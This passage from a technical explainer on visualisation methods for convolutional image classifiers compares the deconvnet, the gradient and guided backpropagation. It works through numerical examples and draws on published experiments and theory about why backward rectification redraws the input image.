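F1 U1 F2 U2 F3 z3.

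With the switches fixed, every step is linear, so the reconstruction from a whole layer is the sum of the reconstructions from its individual activations. Zeiler and colleagues could therefore display each one separately. For a photograph of a woman, the second-strongest activation in the fourth layer reconstructed her left eye, mouth and left shoulder, and the third-strongest mainly reconstructed her hair.

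In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus applied the same downward path to networks trained to classify images, which changed what the pictures mean. The earlier models learned to reconstruct images, so an activation's picture was its actual share of the reconstruction. A classifier doesn't learn to reconstruct anything, and the deconvnet only reuses the classifier's kernels in the opposite direction.

### From one activation back to the pixels

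The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the image through the network and record the pooling switches.
2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Unpool, by putting each value back in the position that held the maximum.
4. Rectify, by setting negative values to zero.
5. Filter with the transposed kernels, which gives a signal for the layer below.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the signal reaches the pixels.

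The procedure skips unpooling where the network has no pooling layer. The network that Zeiler and Fergus studied also contained contrast normalisation, which rescales activations relative to those in other feature maps. They left this step out when projecting activations back towards the input.

The following example shows steps 3 and 4 for a 4-by-4 feature map with four pooling regions. Each region's values run left to right, top row first.

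| Region | Values in the forward pass | Position of the maximum | Signal from above | After unpooling | After rectifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1, 4, 2, 0 | top right | 2 | 0, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 0 |
| Top right | 0, 3, 1, 2 | top right | -1 | 0, -1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Bottom left | 5, 0, 1, 2 | top left | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Bottom right | 0, 0, 6, 1 | bottom left | 3 | 0, 0, 3, 0 | 0, 0, 3, 0 |

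The switches restore the positions of the maxima but not their values, and the other values in each region are lost. The documentation for *MaxUnpool2d*, a function in the machine-learning library PyTorch, therefore calls unpooling a "partial inverse". It also warns that results can vary from run to run if the same position appears twice among the switches. This can happen in the network that Zeiler and Fergus used, because its 3-by-3 pooling regions overlap, so one position can hold the maximum of two regions.

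Once a unit is chosen, its pictures for two images can differ in overall strength, but any other difference must come from the switches. The kernels are the same for every image, the rectification depends only on the signal coming down, and the size of the starting activation only scales the whole picture.

An experiment in *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013), also by Zeiler and Fergus, supports this. The paper's network picks a position in each pooling region at random, with stronger activations more likely to be picked. When the researchers projected third-layer activations for a photograph of a horse, the resulting images showed many of the photograph's edges, much as they did with max pooling. When every position was equally likely, almost all the structure disappeared, especially if the change affected the lower layers.

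### Filtering without inverting the convolution

Step 5 is a transposed convolution, or multiplication by Cᵀ. Zeiler and Fergus describe it as flipping each kernel vertically and horizontally. A one-dimensional example shows how this works. Sliding the kernel (1, -1) along the signal (3, 1, 2) gives

3 - 1 = 2 and 1 - 2 = -1,

so the output is (2, -1). To go back, add a zero at each end, which gives (0, 2, -1, 0), and slide the flipped kernel (-1, 1) along it. The result is (2, -3, 1), the same as multiplying (2, -1) by Cᵀ.

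The result has the right length, but it is not the original signal. No method could recover that signal from the output alone, because (4, 2, 3) also gives the output (2, -1). Zeiler and Fergus wrote in 2013 that the transposed kernels invert the convolution, and changed this to "approximately invert" in the 2014 published version.

If the forward kernel moves more than one pixel at a time, the backward step needs more zeros. Dumoulin and Visin show that for a stride of 2 (two pixels at a time), the equivalent operation first inserts a zero between neighbouring values. The documentation for PyTorch's *ConvTranspose2d*, which performs this step, still lists "deconvolution" as another name for it and refers readers to the 2010 paper, which used actual deconvolution.

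### The reason for rectifying

The 2011 model did not rectify the signal as it passed from the feature maps back to the input, and its feature maps could contain negative values. Because a ReLU network's feature maps are never negative, Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that a valid reconstruction of them should not be either, so they passed the signal through a ReLU at each layer.

This reasoning is sound if the signal estimates the feature map, but transposed kernels do not generally produce such an estimate. In the table above, the signal is -1 where the feature map held 3. A negative value in the layer directly below the chosen unit comes from a negative weight and marks a feature that lowered the unit's activation. Rectifying removes these negative values, so the picture shows more of what excited the unit than of what inhibited it.

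Rectifying also means that the pictures of separate activations do not sum to the picture of those activations together. If one activation sends 2 to a position and another sends -1, rectifying them separately gives 2 and 0, which sum to 2, but rectifying their sum gives 1. Zeiler and Fergus acknowledged that their method shows a single activation and not the joint activity of a layer.

In a footnote to the 2014 version, Zeiler and Fergus reported that they had also tried the forward mask, which ordinary backpropagation uses, but that the pictures were "significantly less clear". The rule is therefore a heuristic, supported by an argument about valid reconstructions and by how the results looked. Clearer pictures are easier to interpret, but they do not necessarily show more accurately what activated the unit.

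### Features from layer 2 to layer 5

Zeiler and Fergus trained a network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers on the 1.3 million training images of the 2012 ImageNet challenge. For randomly selected feature maps, they found the nine strongest activations across the validation images, projected each down to the pixels, and displayed the results beside the original patches.

The features became more complex from layer to layer. Layer 2 responded to corners and other combinations of edges and colours, and layer 3 to textures such as mesh patterns and printed text. Many features in layer 4, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, were specific to certain classes. Layer 5 responded to whole objects, including keyboards and dogs, in various poses.

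The nine patches for one feature map in layer 5 seemed to have little in common, but their projections all emphasised the grass in the background. In his thesis, *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2014), Zeiler remarked that the projections contain little background because it is irrelevant to the class. The grass feature suggests that this is not always true.

Nine examples give some idea of how much a pattern can vary, which a single optimised image cannot. But the nine were the strongest responses among 50,000 images. A feature map that responds strongly to dogs' faces may respond moderately to many other things, and these weaker responses also affect the class scores.

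Zeiler and Fergus used the same technique to follow features during training. Features in the lower layers settled within a few passes through the training data, while those in the upper layers took 40 to 50 passes to develop. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that networks should be trained until they fully converge.

### Changing the first layer

The pictures also helped Zeiler and Fergus improve a network. They began with the design by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues that had won the 2012 ImageNet challenge. Its first layer used 11-by-11 kernels with a stride of 4. The kernels captured very fine and very coarse detail but little in between, and the second-layer pictures contained aliasing, false patterns that appear when sampling is too sparse. Zeiler and Fergus attributed the aliasing to the large stride. They reduced the kernels to 7 by 7 and the stride to 2, and the aliasing disappeared.

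The table compares the error rates of single networks on the validation images. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the highest-ranked class is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which the correct class is not among the five highest. The third row comes from Zeiler's thesis, and the others come from his paper with Fergus.

| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Replication of the 2012 design | 40.5% | 18.1% |
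| 7-by-7 kernels, stride 2 | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| 11-by-11 kernels, stride 4, more feature maps in layers 3 to 5 | 38.3% | 16.4% |
| 7-by-7 kernels, stride 2, more feature maps in layers 3 to 5 | 37.5% | 16.0% |

The second network made fewer errors than the first, but the new first layer may not account for the whole improvement. Zeiler and Fergus also used a stride of 2 in the second layer and connected layers 3 to 5 fully, whereas the 2012 design had split them between two processors. The third network kept the old first layer and did just as well with more feature maps higher up. The last two rows give a better estimate of how much the changes to the early layers helped. Top-1 error fell by about 0.8 percentage points and top-5 error by about 0.4, although training may have differed in other ways.

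The diagnosis also depended only partly on the deconvnet, because the gap in the first layer's kernels was visible in the kernels themselves. The aliasing in the second layer showed up only in the deconvnet's projections.

### The grey-square test

Zeiler and Fergus checked the deconvnet's pictures with a second method, occlusion sensitivity. They covered part of an image with a grey square, ran the network and recorded the result, then repeated this with the square in many positions to map how much each region matters. This method treats the network as a black box and needs a separate forward pass for every position, whereas the deconvnet needs one pass in each direction.

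For each position of the square, they recorded the total activity of the feature map in layer 5 that had responded most strongly to the uncovered image, the probability of the correct class, and the class the network ranked highest. The paper shows three images:

- In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the strongest feature map responded to the dog's face. Covering the face sharply reduced both the map's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network chose "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible.
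- In a photograph of a car labelled "car wheel", the strongest feature map responded to text on the car, but the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel.
- In a photograph of an Afghan hound with several other objects, the strongest feature map responded to faces, but the probability depended on the dog.

The feature map's activity fell when the square covered the region that appeared in its deconvnet picture. Zeiler and Fergus took this as validation of their other pictures too. The test supports the pictures as a guide to where the relevant pattern is, but it doesn't show that the lines and textures within that region are the ones that activated the unit, because an ordinary crop of the same region would also have passed.

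The second and third images also show why a deconvnet picture of a strong feature does not necessarily explain the classification. The network combines many feature maps, and the most active one may have little influence on the winning class.

The class probabilities are a separate test of whether the network recognises the object or relies on its surroundings. They dropped when the object was covered, so the object clearly mattered in these three examples. The network may still have relied partly on the background, and three images are too few to show how often the object matters.

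In the 2013 version of the paper, Zeiler and Fergus also used occlusion to test whether the network treats the same part of different dogs similarly. They took five front-facing photographs of dogs, covered the same part of the face in each and compared how the network's features changed. A lower score means more features changed in the same direction across the five photographs. In layer 5, the scores were 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for randomly chosen parts. The lower scores suggest that the network had learned some correspondence between the same parts of different dogs' faces without any labels for them, although five photographs are a small sample. In layer 7, the difference almost disappeared.

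A grey square can also introduce new features. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* that convolutional networks are very sensitive to edges, so a patch of a single colour may affect the output in unpredictable ways. In their experiments, the colour of the patch changed how important the covered features seemed. Their software therefore lets users choose the colour or fill the patch with random pixel values, which are less likely to create a feature by accident.

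## Deconvolution, backpropagation and guided backpropagation compared layer by layer

The deconvnet and backpropagation both start from one unit and carry a signal down through the network to the pixels. About a month after Zeiler and Fergus posted their paper, Simonyan and colleagues compared the two procedures one type of layer at a time. They found that both do the same arithmetic in convolutional and max-pooling layers. The procedures differ in ReLU layers, so the deconvnet's output is not a derivative of the network.

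### Convolutional and pooling layers

Let f be the activation to explain, and let X and Y be the input and output of one layer. Backpropagation starts with the derivative of f with respect to Y and works out the derivative with respect to X. The deconvnet starts with a reconstruction R_Y of the output and works out a reconstruction R_X of the input. For a convolution with kernel K, the two steps are

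∂f/∂X = ∂f/∂Y ⋆ K̂

R_X = R_Y ⋆ K̂,

where ⋆ stands for convolution and K̂ is the flipped kernel.

Zeiler and Fergus flipped the kernel to approximately undo the convolution. In backpropagation, the flip follows from the chain rule. Suppose the kernel (1, -1) slides along three pixels p, q and r, giving the outputs p - q and q - r. If signals g1 and g2 arrive at these outputs, the chain rule gives q the value -g1 + g2. The kernel's weights appear in reverse order because q was under the second weight for the first output and under the first weight for the second. With signals of 2 and -1, q receives -3, which is also the middle value that the deconvnet produced for the same kernel and signals.

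In max pooling, both procedures use the switches to send the signal to the position that held the maximum. When pooling regions overlap and one position holds the maximum of two regions, the chain rule adds the two signals. An unpooling step that overwrites one with the other is therefore not equivalent to backpropagation.

### The ReLU layer

For a ReLU layer, Simonyan and colleagues write

∂f/∂X = ∂f/∂Y × 1[X > 0]

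R_X = R_Y × 1[R_Y > 0],

where 1[...] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Backpropagation keeps the signal where the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass. The deconvnet keeps it where the backward signal itself is positive, whatever happened in the forward pass.

According to Grün and colleagues, backpropagation removes values based on the image and the layers below, whereas the deconvnet removes them based on the signal from the layers above. The deconvnet therefore keeps the units that had a beneficial effect on the chosen activation.

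| Layer | Backpropagation | Deconvnet |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Convolve with the flipped kernel | Convolve with the flipped kernel |
| Max pooling | Send the signal to the position of the maximum | Send the signal to the position of the maximum |
| ReLU | Keep the signal where the forward input was positive | Keep the signal where it is positive |
| Contrast normalisation | Multiply by the derivative of the normalisation | Skip the layer |

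The last row comes from a comparison that Zeiler and Fergus added to the 2014 version of their paper. They described the deconvnet as similar to backpropagating a single strong activation, except in how it treats ReLUs and contrast normalisation. In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi tried both ways of handling the normalisation and found little difference, though skipping the layer made the deconvnet pictures slightly sharper.

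The two procedures also differ in their starting value, which is 1 for backpropagation and the activation itself for the deconvnet. For a unit inside a ReLU network, this difference affects only the overall brightness of the picture, because the activation cannot be negative. But a class score can be negative, and starting from a negative score would reverse every sign before the first rectification. The comparisons below therefore start with 1 for every method.

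### Does the gradient generalise the deconvnet?

Simonyan and colleagues concluded that gradient-based visualisation "can be seen as the generalisation" of the deconvnet. They reasoned that the gradient method works for a unit in any layer, whereas Zeiler and Fergus had visualised only convolutional layers.

The gradient applies more widely than the deconvnet because it exists for almost any layer a designer might use, while the deconvnet needs a hand-made reverse step for each new type. Both methods handle fully connected layers the same way, by multiplying by the transposed weight matrix. Later researchers ran the deconvnet from class scores without difficulty.

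Strictly, a generalisation of the deconvnet would include it as a special case. The gradient does not, because no choice of unit or starting value makes backpropagation follow the deconvnet's rule at a ReLU. The two methods agree only if their rules happen to remove the same signals. For a unit in the first convolutional layer they always agree, apart from brightness, because no further ReLU lies between that unit and the pixels, so both display its kernel. For a unit in the second layer, the signal also passes through the first layer's ReLUs, where backpropagation keeps the weights from units that were active and the deconvnet keeps the weights that are positive. Each further layer adds another set of ReLUs where the two can differ.

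Simonyan and colleagues were more careful earlier in the same section, where they called the deconvnet's reconstruction "either equivalent or similar to" computing the gradient. Mahendran and Vedaldi later compared ways of reversing a network and found that only ordinary backpropagation has an immediate interpretation, as the derivative of the network.

Anyone can check a derivative's prediction by changing a pixel slightly and running the network again. By contrast, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, point out that no formula connects the values in a deconvnet map to the classifier's output, because the procedure discards negative signals and does not normalise the rest.

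### Guided backpropagation

In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) combined the two conditions in guided backpropagation, which passes a signal through a ReLU only if the unit was active in the forward pass and the signal is positive. The name refers to the additional guidance from the layers above. Negative signals belong to units that lower the activation under study, which Springenberg and colleagues wanted to exclude from the visualization.

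In the table, z is the ReLU's input in the forward pass and R is the signal arriving from above.

| Method | Signal sent down | Uses the forward mask | Uses backward rectification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1[z > 0] × R | Yes | No |
| Deconvnet | max(0, R) | No | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation | 1[z > 0] × max(0, R) | Yes | Yes |

The order of the two operations in the last row makes no difference. Applying the mask first and rectifying afterwards gives the same result.

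Springenberg and colleagues stated that neither the deconvnet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient, only an "imputed" version of it. Mahendran and Vedaldi later arrived at the same combination as guided backpropagation and named it DeSaliNet.

### The three rules in the example network

At x = (2, 1), h1 and h2 are active and h3 is off. Each method starts with 1 at a class score and multiplies it by that class's weights, so the hidden units receive (2, -1, 3) for class A and (2, -3, 3) for class B. Each method then applies its own ReLU rule and multiplies the result by Wᵀ.

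| Method | Class | Signal below the ReLUs (h1, h2, h3) | Result for (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | A | (2, -1, 0) | (2, -3) |
| Backpropagation | B | (2, -3, 0) | (2, -5) |
| Deconvnet | A | (2, 0, 3) | (-1, 1) |
| Deconvnet | B | (2, 0, 3) | (-1, 1) |
| Guided backpropagation | A | (2, 0, 0) | (2, -2) |
| Guided backpropagation | B | (2, 0, 0) | (2, -2) |

For example, the deconvnet's result for x1 is 2 × 1 + 3 × (-1) = -1, because x1 has a weight of 1 in h1 and -1 in h3.

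The scores of A and B differ only in the weight on h2, which is -1 for A and -3 for B. Both weights are negative, so backward rectification replaces them with zero. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation therefore give the same map for both classes, although the network predicts A with probability 0.88. The gradient keeps the negative weights and gives a different map for each class.

The deconvnet also passes a signal of 3 through h3, which was off and played no part in the score. A small change in the input has no effect on h3, yet this signal reverses the signs of the result. Raising x1 by 0.1 raises the score of A by 0.2, as the gradient predicts, but the deconvnet gives x1 a value of -1. Guided backpropagation blocks h3 and gets both signs right. However, it understates the effect of x2, giving -2 where the true derivative is -3 for A and -5 for B.

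The two rectifying methods still preserve some differences between classes. If B's weight on h2 were 3 instead of -3, the deconvnet would give (-1, 4) for B and guided backpropagation would give (2, 1), and each map would differ from the same method's map for A. The methods lose a difference when it lies entirely in negative signals. How often that happens in trained image classifiers has to be measured experimentally.

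### Which function the maps describe

In a network with one hidden layer, guided backpropagation gives the exact gradient of an altered score, in which every negative weight from a hidden unit to the score is replaced by zero. In the example, the altered score is 2h1 + 3h3 for both classes, so it omits h2, the only hidden unit that decides between A and B. Multiplying the guided backpropagation result by the input gives 4 and -2, which sum to 2, the value of the altered score at this input. The true scores are 1 and -1.

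The deconvnet's result is the gradient of a function with two alterations. The negative weights are zero and the ReLUs are gone, which leaves

2(x1 - x2) + 3(x2 - x1) = x2 - x1.

The gradient of this function is (-1, 1) at every point, so the deconvnet gives the same result for every input to the example network. More generally, Samek and colleagues pointed out that, in a network without pooling, the deconvnet shows features that are important on average and cannot explain an individual image.

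They also suggested that the deconvnet's rule helps it capture a whole object rather than scattered local details, because rectification changes smoothly with the signal, whereas the forward mask makes the gradient jump when a unit switches on or off. In the example, crossing the line x1 = x2 changes the gradient for A from (2, -3) to (-3, 2) and the guided backpropagation result from (2, -2) to (-3, 3), while the deconvnet result stays at (-1, 1). The deconvnet result is stable here only because it does not depend on the input. In a network with max pooling, it also jumps when a switch changes.

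In deeper networks, deleting a fixed set of weights does not generally reproduce guided backpropagation for every image, because whether the signal reaching a lower unit is negative depends on which units above it are active.

### Comparing classes before or after rectifying

In the example, the gradient for A minus the gradient for B is (0, 2), which shows what separates the two classes. The same subtraction gives (0, 0) for both guided backpropagation and the deconvnet, because both methods have already discarded the information about h2.

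Subtracting output B from output A before the backward pass changes the result. Starting the pass with 1 at A and -1 at B sends (0, 2, 0) to the hidden units. The only nonzero signal is positive and h2 is active, so all three methods give (0, 2). Swapping the signs, to find what favours B over A, sends (0, -2, 0). Backpropagation then gives (0, -2), but deconvolution and guided backpropagation set the negative signal to zero and give a blank map.

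Backpropagation avoids these discrepancies because each of its steps is linear in the backward signal, even though the network is not linear in its input. Signals can therefore be added or subtracted at any stage with the same result. Backward rectification is not linear, so a contrastive map made with guided backpropagation depends on when the signals are subtracted and on which class is subtracted from the other.

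### The experiments on a network without pooling

Springenberg and colleagues developed guided backpropagation for a network that had no max pooling, and so no switches for the deconvnet to use. They mainly wanted to find out whether image classifiers need max pooling, so they replaced each pooling layer with a convolutional layer that moves two pixels at a time, which shrinks the feature maps by the same amount. On CIFAR-10, their best network without pooling had an error of 9.08%, compared with 9.31% for a network of about the same size that kept its pooling layers.

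They then trained a larger version, with 12 convolutional layers and no max pooling, on ImageNet. This was the network they wanted to visualise. Its top-1 error was 41.2%, close to the 40.7% of a single network of the 2012 winning design, and it had about one-sixth as many parameters.

Without switches, the deconvnet does not depend on the image, so Springenberg and colleagues first ran it without one to see what each kernel had learned in general. This produced clear patterns for the first three layers but no sharp, recognisable structure for higher layers. They explained that units in higher layers respond to many different versions of a pattern, so no single picture can represent what activates them. A useful picture of such a unit has to start from a particular image.

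Guided backpropagation gets this information from the forward mask. Springenberg and colleagues describe this pattern of active ReLUs as taking the place of the switches.

To compare the methods fairly, "Striving for Simplicity: The All Convolutional Net" replaced the trained network's larger strides with 2-by-2 max pooling, without retraining, so that the network could provide switches. For several images, the paper used all three methods to visualise the largest activation in the last convolutional layer and in the layer just before the softmax. The deconvnet failed completely without switches, while guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without them. The difference in image quality was striking in the highest layers.

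Springenberg and colleagues recognised that this test may have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, because the network had been trained without pooling. As a control, they visualised units in the last layer of CaffeNet, a publicly available network trained with max pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures than the deconvnet.

The experiments are good evidence that the deconvnet depends on pooling switches and that the forward mask can replace them. They are weaker evidence that the pictures explain the network's output, because Springenberg and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and their side-by-side comparisons showed only the largest activation for each image. A method that draws the same picture for every class, as guided backpropagation does in the example network, would have passed this visual check.

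### Variants in software and practice

Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, implements the deconvnet's rule and guided backpropagation with almost the same code, and a single setting switches between them. Both modify ordinary backpropagation at each ReLU. For guided backpropagation, Captum rectifies the signal after the forward mask is applied. For the deconvnet, it rectifies the signal from before the mask and passes that on.

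Captum modifies the backward pass only at ReLUs defined as separate modules. According to its documentation, the method does not work properly if the network calls ReLU as a function instead. Such a ReLU keeps its ordinary derivative, so if a network called all its ReLUs this way, Captum's guided backpropagation would return the plain gradient. The same would happen in a network that used only other activation functions.

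Researchers also differ on which ReLUs to modify. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tested two variants of both the deconvnet and guided backpropagation, one that changed every ReLU in the network and one that changed only those in convolutional layers. In the second variant, negative signals pass back through the fully connected layers, where the network combines features into class scores. Studies that report results for "guided backpropagation" may therefore have used different methods.

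Guided backpropagation remains in use outside computer vision. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) used it to show which parts of a recording of the heart's electrical activity mattered to a class score. According to the paper, blocking negative gradients focuses the map on features that "positively influence the network activation". This describes the hidden units, but not every entry of the final map. In the example, guided backpropagation gives x2 a value of -2, because x2 lowers h1 and h1 supports the class. The map can therefore include evidence against a class that acts by weakening a supporting unit, while leaving out evidence that acts by strengthening an opposing one, such as h2.

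### Agreement in a linear model

The three methods differ only at ReLUs, so they give identical results in a network that has none. Removing the ReLUs from the example network leaves

S_A = 2(x1 - x2) - x2 + 3(x2 - x1) = -x1

S_B = 2(x1 - x2) - 3x2 + 3(x2 - x1) = -x1 - 2x2.

Each method now multiplies the class's weights by Wᵀ without removing anything. All three give (-1, 0) for A and (-1, -2) for B, which are the weights of the two linear scores. The negative weights on h2 remain, and the maps differ between classes again.

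For the gradient, this is the right answer, since the weights of a linear model are its sensitivities. The deconvnet has a different purpose, which is to show the input pattern that caused an activation. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, demonstrated with a small example that the weights may not show this pattern. Each of their inputs is the sum of two parts:

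x = y × (1, 0) + noise × (1, 1).

The model has to recover y. The noise affects both inputs equally, so subtracting one from the other removes it, and the best weights are (1, -1). If y is 0.5 and the noise is 3, the input is (3.5, 3) and the model correctly returns 0.5. The pattern that carries y is (1, 0), because y affects only the first input. The second input contains only noise, yet its weight is equal in magnitude to the first. All three methods return (1, -1), so even in a network this simple, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation fail to show the pattern they are meant to show. Kindermans and colleagues proposed estimating the pattern from data instead of taking it from the weights.

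Because the methods agree in linear models, a linear approximation can explain them only in part. Simonyan and colleagues justified saliency maps by treating the network as linear near one image. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that this account cannot explain why the deconvnet and guided backpropagation give clearer pictures than the gradient, or why those pictures change less from class to class. An explanation must account for what each method does at the ReLUs.

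## Why rectifying the backward signal redraws the image

The deconvnet and guided backpropagation produce recognisable outlines of objects, while the gradient of the same network produces speckle. The backward pass starts from a class score, which is a single number, so the outlines must come from somewhere else. Mahendran and Vedaldi traced them to information that the backward pass takes from the forward pass. Nie and colleagues then explained mathematically why rectifying the backward signal turns this information into a picture of the input.

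### Eight ways to reverse a network

Mahendran and Vedaldi put a 1 at a chosen unit in an upper layer and a 0 at every other unit, then sent these numbers back down to the pixels. Convolutional and fully connected layers need only their own weights for this. ReLU and max-pooling layers can also use the masks and pooling switches recorded during the image's forward pass. The resulting picture therefore depends on both the chosen unit and these masks and switches.

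They independently varied whether to use the switches or put each value back in the centre of its pooling region, whether to apply the forward masks, and whether to rectify the backward signal. The table shows the eight combinations, with the side information in brackets.

| Step at each ReLU | Unpooling with switches | Unpooling to the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Forward mask and backward rectification | Guided backpropagation (masks and switches) | Unnamed (masks) |
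| Backward rectification only | Deconvnet (switches) | Unnamed (none) |
| Forward mask only | Gradient (masks and switches) | Unnamed (masks) |
| Neither | Unnamed (switches) | Unnamed (none) |

Mahendran and Vedaldi tried all eight versions on a photograph of a trilobite, starting from the most active unit in the last pooling layer. They found that backward rectification was necessary to recover the edges in the photograph, while the switches made the pictures only slightly clearer. A version with rectification and masks but no switches was arguably crisper than the deconvnet. Judging by eye, they concluded that sharpness depends mainly on rectification, then on the masks, and least on the switches.

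### The image matters more than the chosen unit

Zeiler and Fergus used deconvnet pictures to show what activates a particular unit. If the pictures do show this, choosing a different unit for the same image should change them. Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the masks and switches from a photograph of a house and ran the backward pass through the image classifier AlexNet from three starting points: the most active unit, another unit chosen at random, and a random positive mixture of all the units in the layer. The pictures barely differed for any of the three methods, including the gradient, particularly when the pass started from the layer of class scores.

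The pictures did differ in extent between layers, because a unit in a pooling layer depends on only part of the image. This difference reflects the architecture, since a network with random weights produced pictures of similar extent. Rescaling the brightness also showed that a unit's picture covers a larger area than it seems to.

A deconvnet picture can still have some connection with its unit, but much of that connection comes from the choice of image, because Zeiler and Fergus first selected images that activated the unit strongly. Generating an image that maximises the unit's activation avoids this problem, since the process starts from random noise and updates the masks and switches as the image changes.

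Starting from the class scores, the gradient and guided backpropagation produced pictures that emphasised the foreground object whichever class unit the researchers chose, so these pictures did reveal something about the network as a whole. The deconvnet's pictures were nearly uniform. Mahendran and Vedaldi inferred that a method needs the forward masks as well as the switches to pick out the object.

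To measure how much the side information reveals about the image, a second network was trained to reconstruct the image from the first network's output and its masks, its switches, or both. The error with switches alone was 36% lower than with masks alone. With both, the error was 46% lower than with masks alone and 15% lower than with switches alone.

So the switches contain more information about the image than the masks do, although the masks did more to sharpen the pictures. This is possible because the second network could learn how best to use the side information, whereas each backward pass follows a fixed rule.

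### The comparison with Fourier phase

Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the side information to phase in a Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude, or strength, and a phase, which fixes the positions of its peaks. Replacing all the amplitudes with random values but keeping the phases leaves the image's edges recognisable, because edges depend on where the waves line up, which the phases preserve.

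The pooling switches similarly record where features occurred but not how strong they were. Backward rectification supplies the sign. In a Fourier transform, reversing a wave's sign shifts its phase by half a cycle, turning peaks into troughs. In a ReLU network, activations are never negative, and rectification keeps the backward signal from being negative too. Guided backpropagation also zeroes the signal wherever the activation was zero.

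Starting guided backpropagation and the deconvnet from random positive numbers produced results that resembled an image with its original phases and random amplitudes. This is only an analogy, but it helps explain why the starting unit matters so little. Changing the unit changes the strengths of the signals much more than their positions or signs.

### Finding objects with the maps

Mahendran and Vedaldi also used the maps to separate objects from their backgrounds in 4,276 ImageNet images. They started from the highest class score, combined the colour channels as Simonyan and colleagues had, and gave the resulting map to GrabCut, a segmentation algorithm. As a baseline, they gave GrabCut the same Gaussian blob for every image.

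In the table, accuracy is the percentage of pixels on the correct side of the division. Overlap is the area shared by the predicted and true objects, as a percentage of the area that either one covers.

| Map | AlexNet accuracy | AlexNet overlap | VGG-16 accuracy | VGG-16 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 82.82 | 57.07 | 82.45 | 56.33 |
| Guided backpropagation | 82.31 | 55.57 | 83.29 | 56.25 |
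| Deconvnet | 75.85 | 48.26 | 76.52 | 48.16 |
| Fixed Gaussian blob (no network) | 78.97 | 46.27 | 78.97 | 46.27 |

The deconvnet scored only about two points higher than the blob on overlap and lower on pixel accuracy, so its maps gave almost no information about where the object was. The gradient and guided backpropagation did much better. They came close to an earlier method, trained partly on bounding boxes, that scored 84.4 for accuracy and 57.3 for overlap.

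Guided backpropagation did no better than the gradient overall, despite its much sharper pictures. Mahendran and Vedaldi suggested that GrabCut works better with diffuse maps, because maps that concentrate on an object's boundary can leave holes inside it. Only 215 of the test's 445 object categories were among the 1,000 that the networks had learned to classify, so a map could score well by locating objects in general, without showing why the network chose a class.

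### Averaging the filters that responded

Nie and colleagues explained the pictures by studying a network that has learned nothing. It has one convolutional layer with ReLUs, followed by a fully connected layer that produces the class scores. They call it a three-layer network because they count the input. The convolutional layer applies N filters (kernels), each with p weights, to every patch of the image. If w_i is the i-th filter and y_j the j-th patch, the score of class k is

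S_k = sum over i and j of V_ijk × ReLU(w_i · y_j),

where V_ijk is the top weight that connects that filter and position to the class. All the filter weights and top weights are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation c.

For each patch, guided backpropagation adds up the filters that responded, multiplying each by its rectified top weight:

sum over i of max(0, V_ijk) × 1[w_i · y_j > 0] × w_i.

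It then puts this sum at the patch's position in the image. The sum includes only filters that responded to the patch, so it does not look like noise, even though each filter is random noise.

To see why, split a filter into a part along the patch and a part at right angles to it:

w = a × y/|y| + v,

where |y| is the length of the patch as a vector, a is a number and v is the part at right angles. The filter's weighted sum is w · y = a|y|, so the filter responds exactly when a is positive, whatever v is. A Gaussian filter is equally likely to have v or -v, so these parts cancel in the average. The parts along the patch do not cancel, since a is positive for every filter that responded. Counting the other filters as zero, the average is

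E[w × 1[w · y > 0]] = c/√(2π) × y/|y|,

where c/√(2π), about 0.40c, is the average of max(0, a). For the patch (2, 1) and c = 1, the average is about (0.36, 0.18), which has the same proportions as the patch.

The top weights are also random, and their average after rectification is the same 0.40c for every class. They are independent of the filters, so the averages multiply, and each filter contributes on average

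c²/(2π) × y/|y|.

This expression does not depend on the class. With enough filters, the sum for every patch is close to its average, and the overlapping patches redraw the image. Guided backpropagation therefore returns approximately the input, up to an overall scale, whichever class score it starts from, which is the paper's first theorem.

The recovery is exact in the limit only if all patches have the same length |y| and we ignore the image's border. When the lengths differ, dividing by |y| strengthens faint patches relative to strong ones. A region with half the contrast of another appears about as strong, so the picture keeps the image's patterns but evens out their strength.

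### Why the other methods give noise, and how pooling helps

The gradient uses the same active filters but does not rectify the top weights, which average zero. Active filters with positive top weights are therefore balanced, on average, by others with negative ones, so the image cancels out and only random fluctuations remain. Nie and colleagues show in their second theorem that the gradient is approximately Gaussian noise. The gradient still correctly describes the score, which depends on random weights.

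Without max pooling, the deconvnet also gives noise, but for a different reason. It rectifies the top weights but ignores the forward mask, so it averages over all filters, not only those that responded. Positive and negative values of a are equally common among these filters, so the average is zero.

| Method | Average top weight | Average filter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Zero | Along the patch | Noise |
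| Deconvnet without pooling | Positive | Zero | Noise |
| Guided backpropagation | Positive | Along the patch | Image |
| Deconvnet with max pooling | Positive | Roughly along the patch | Approximate image |

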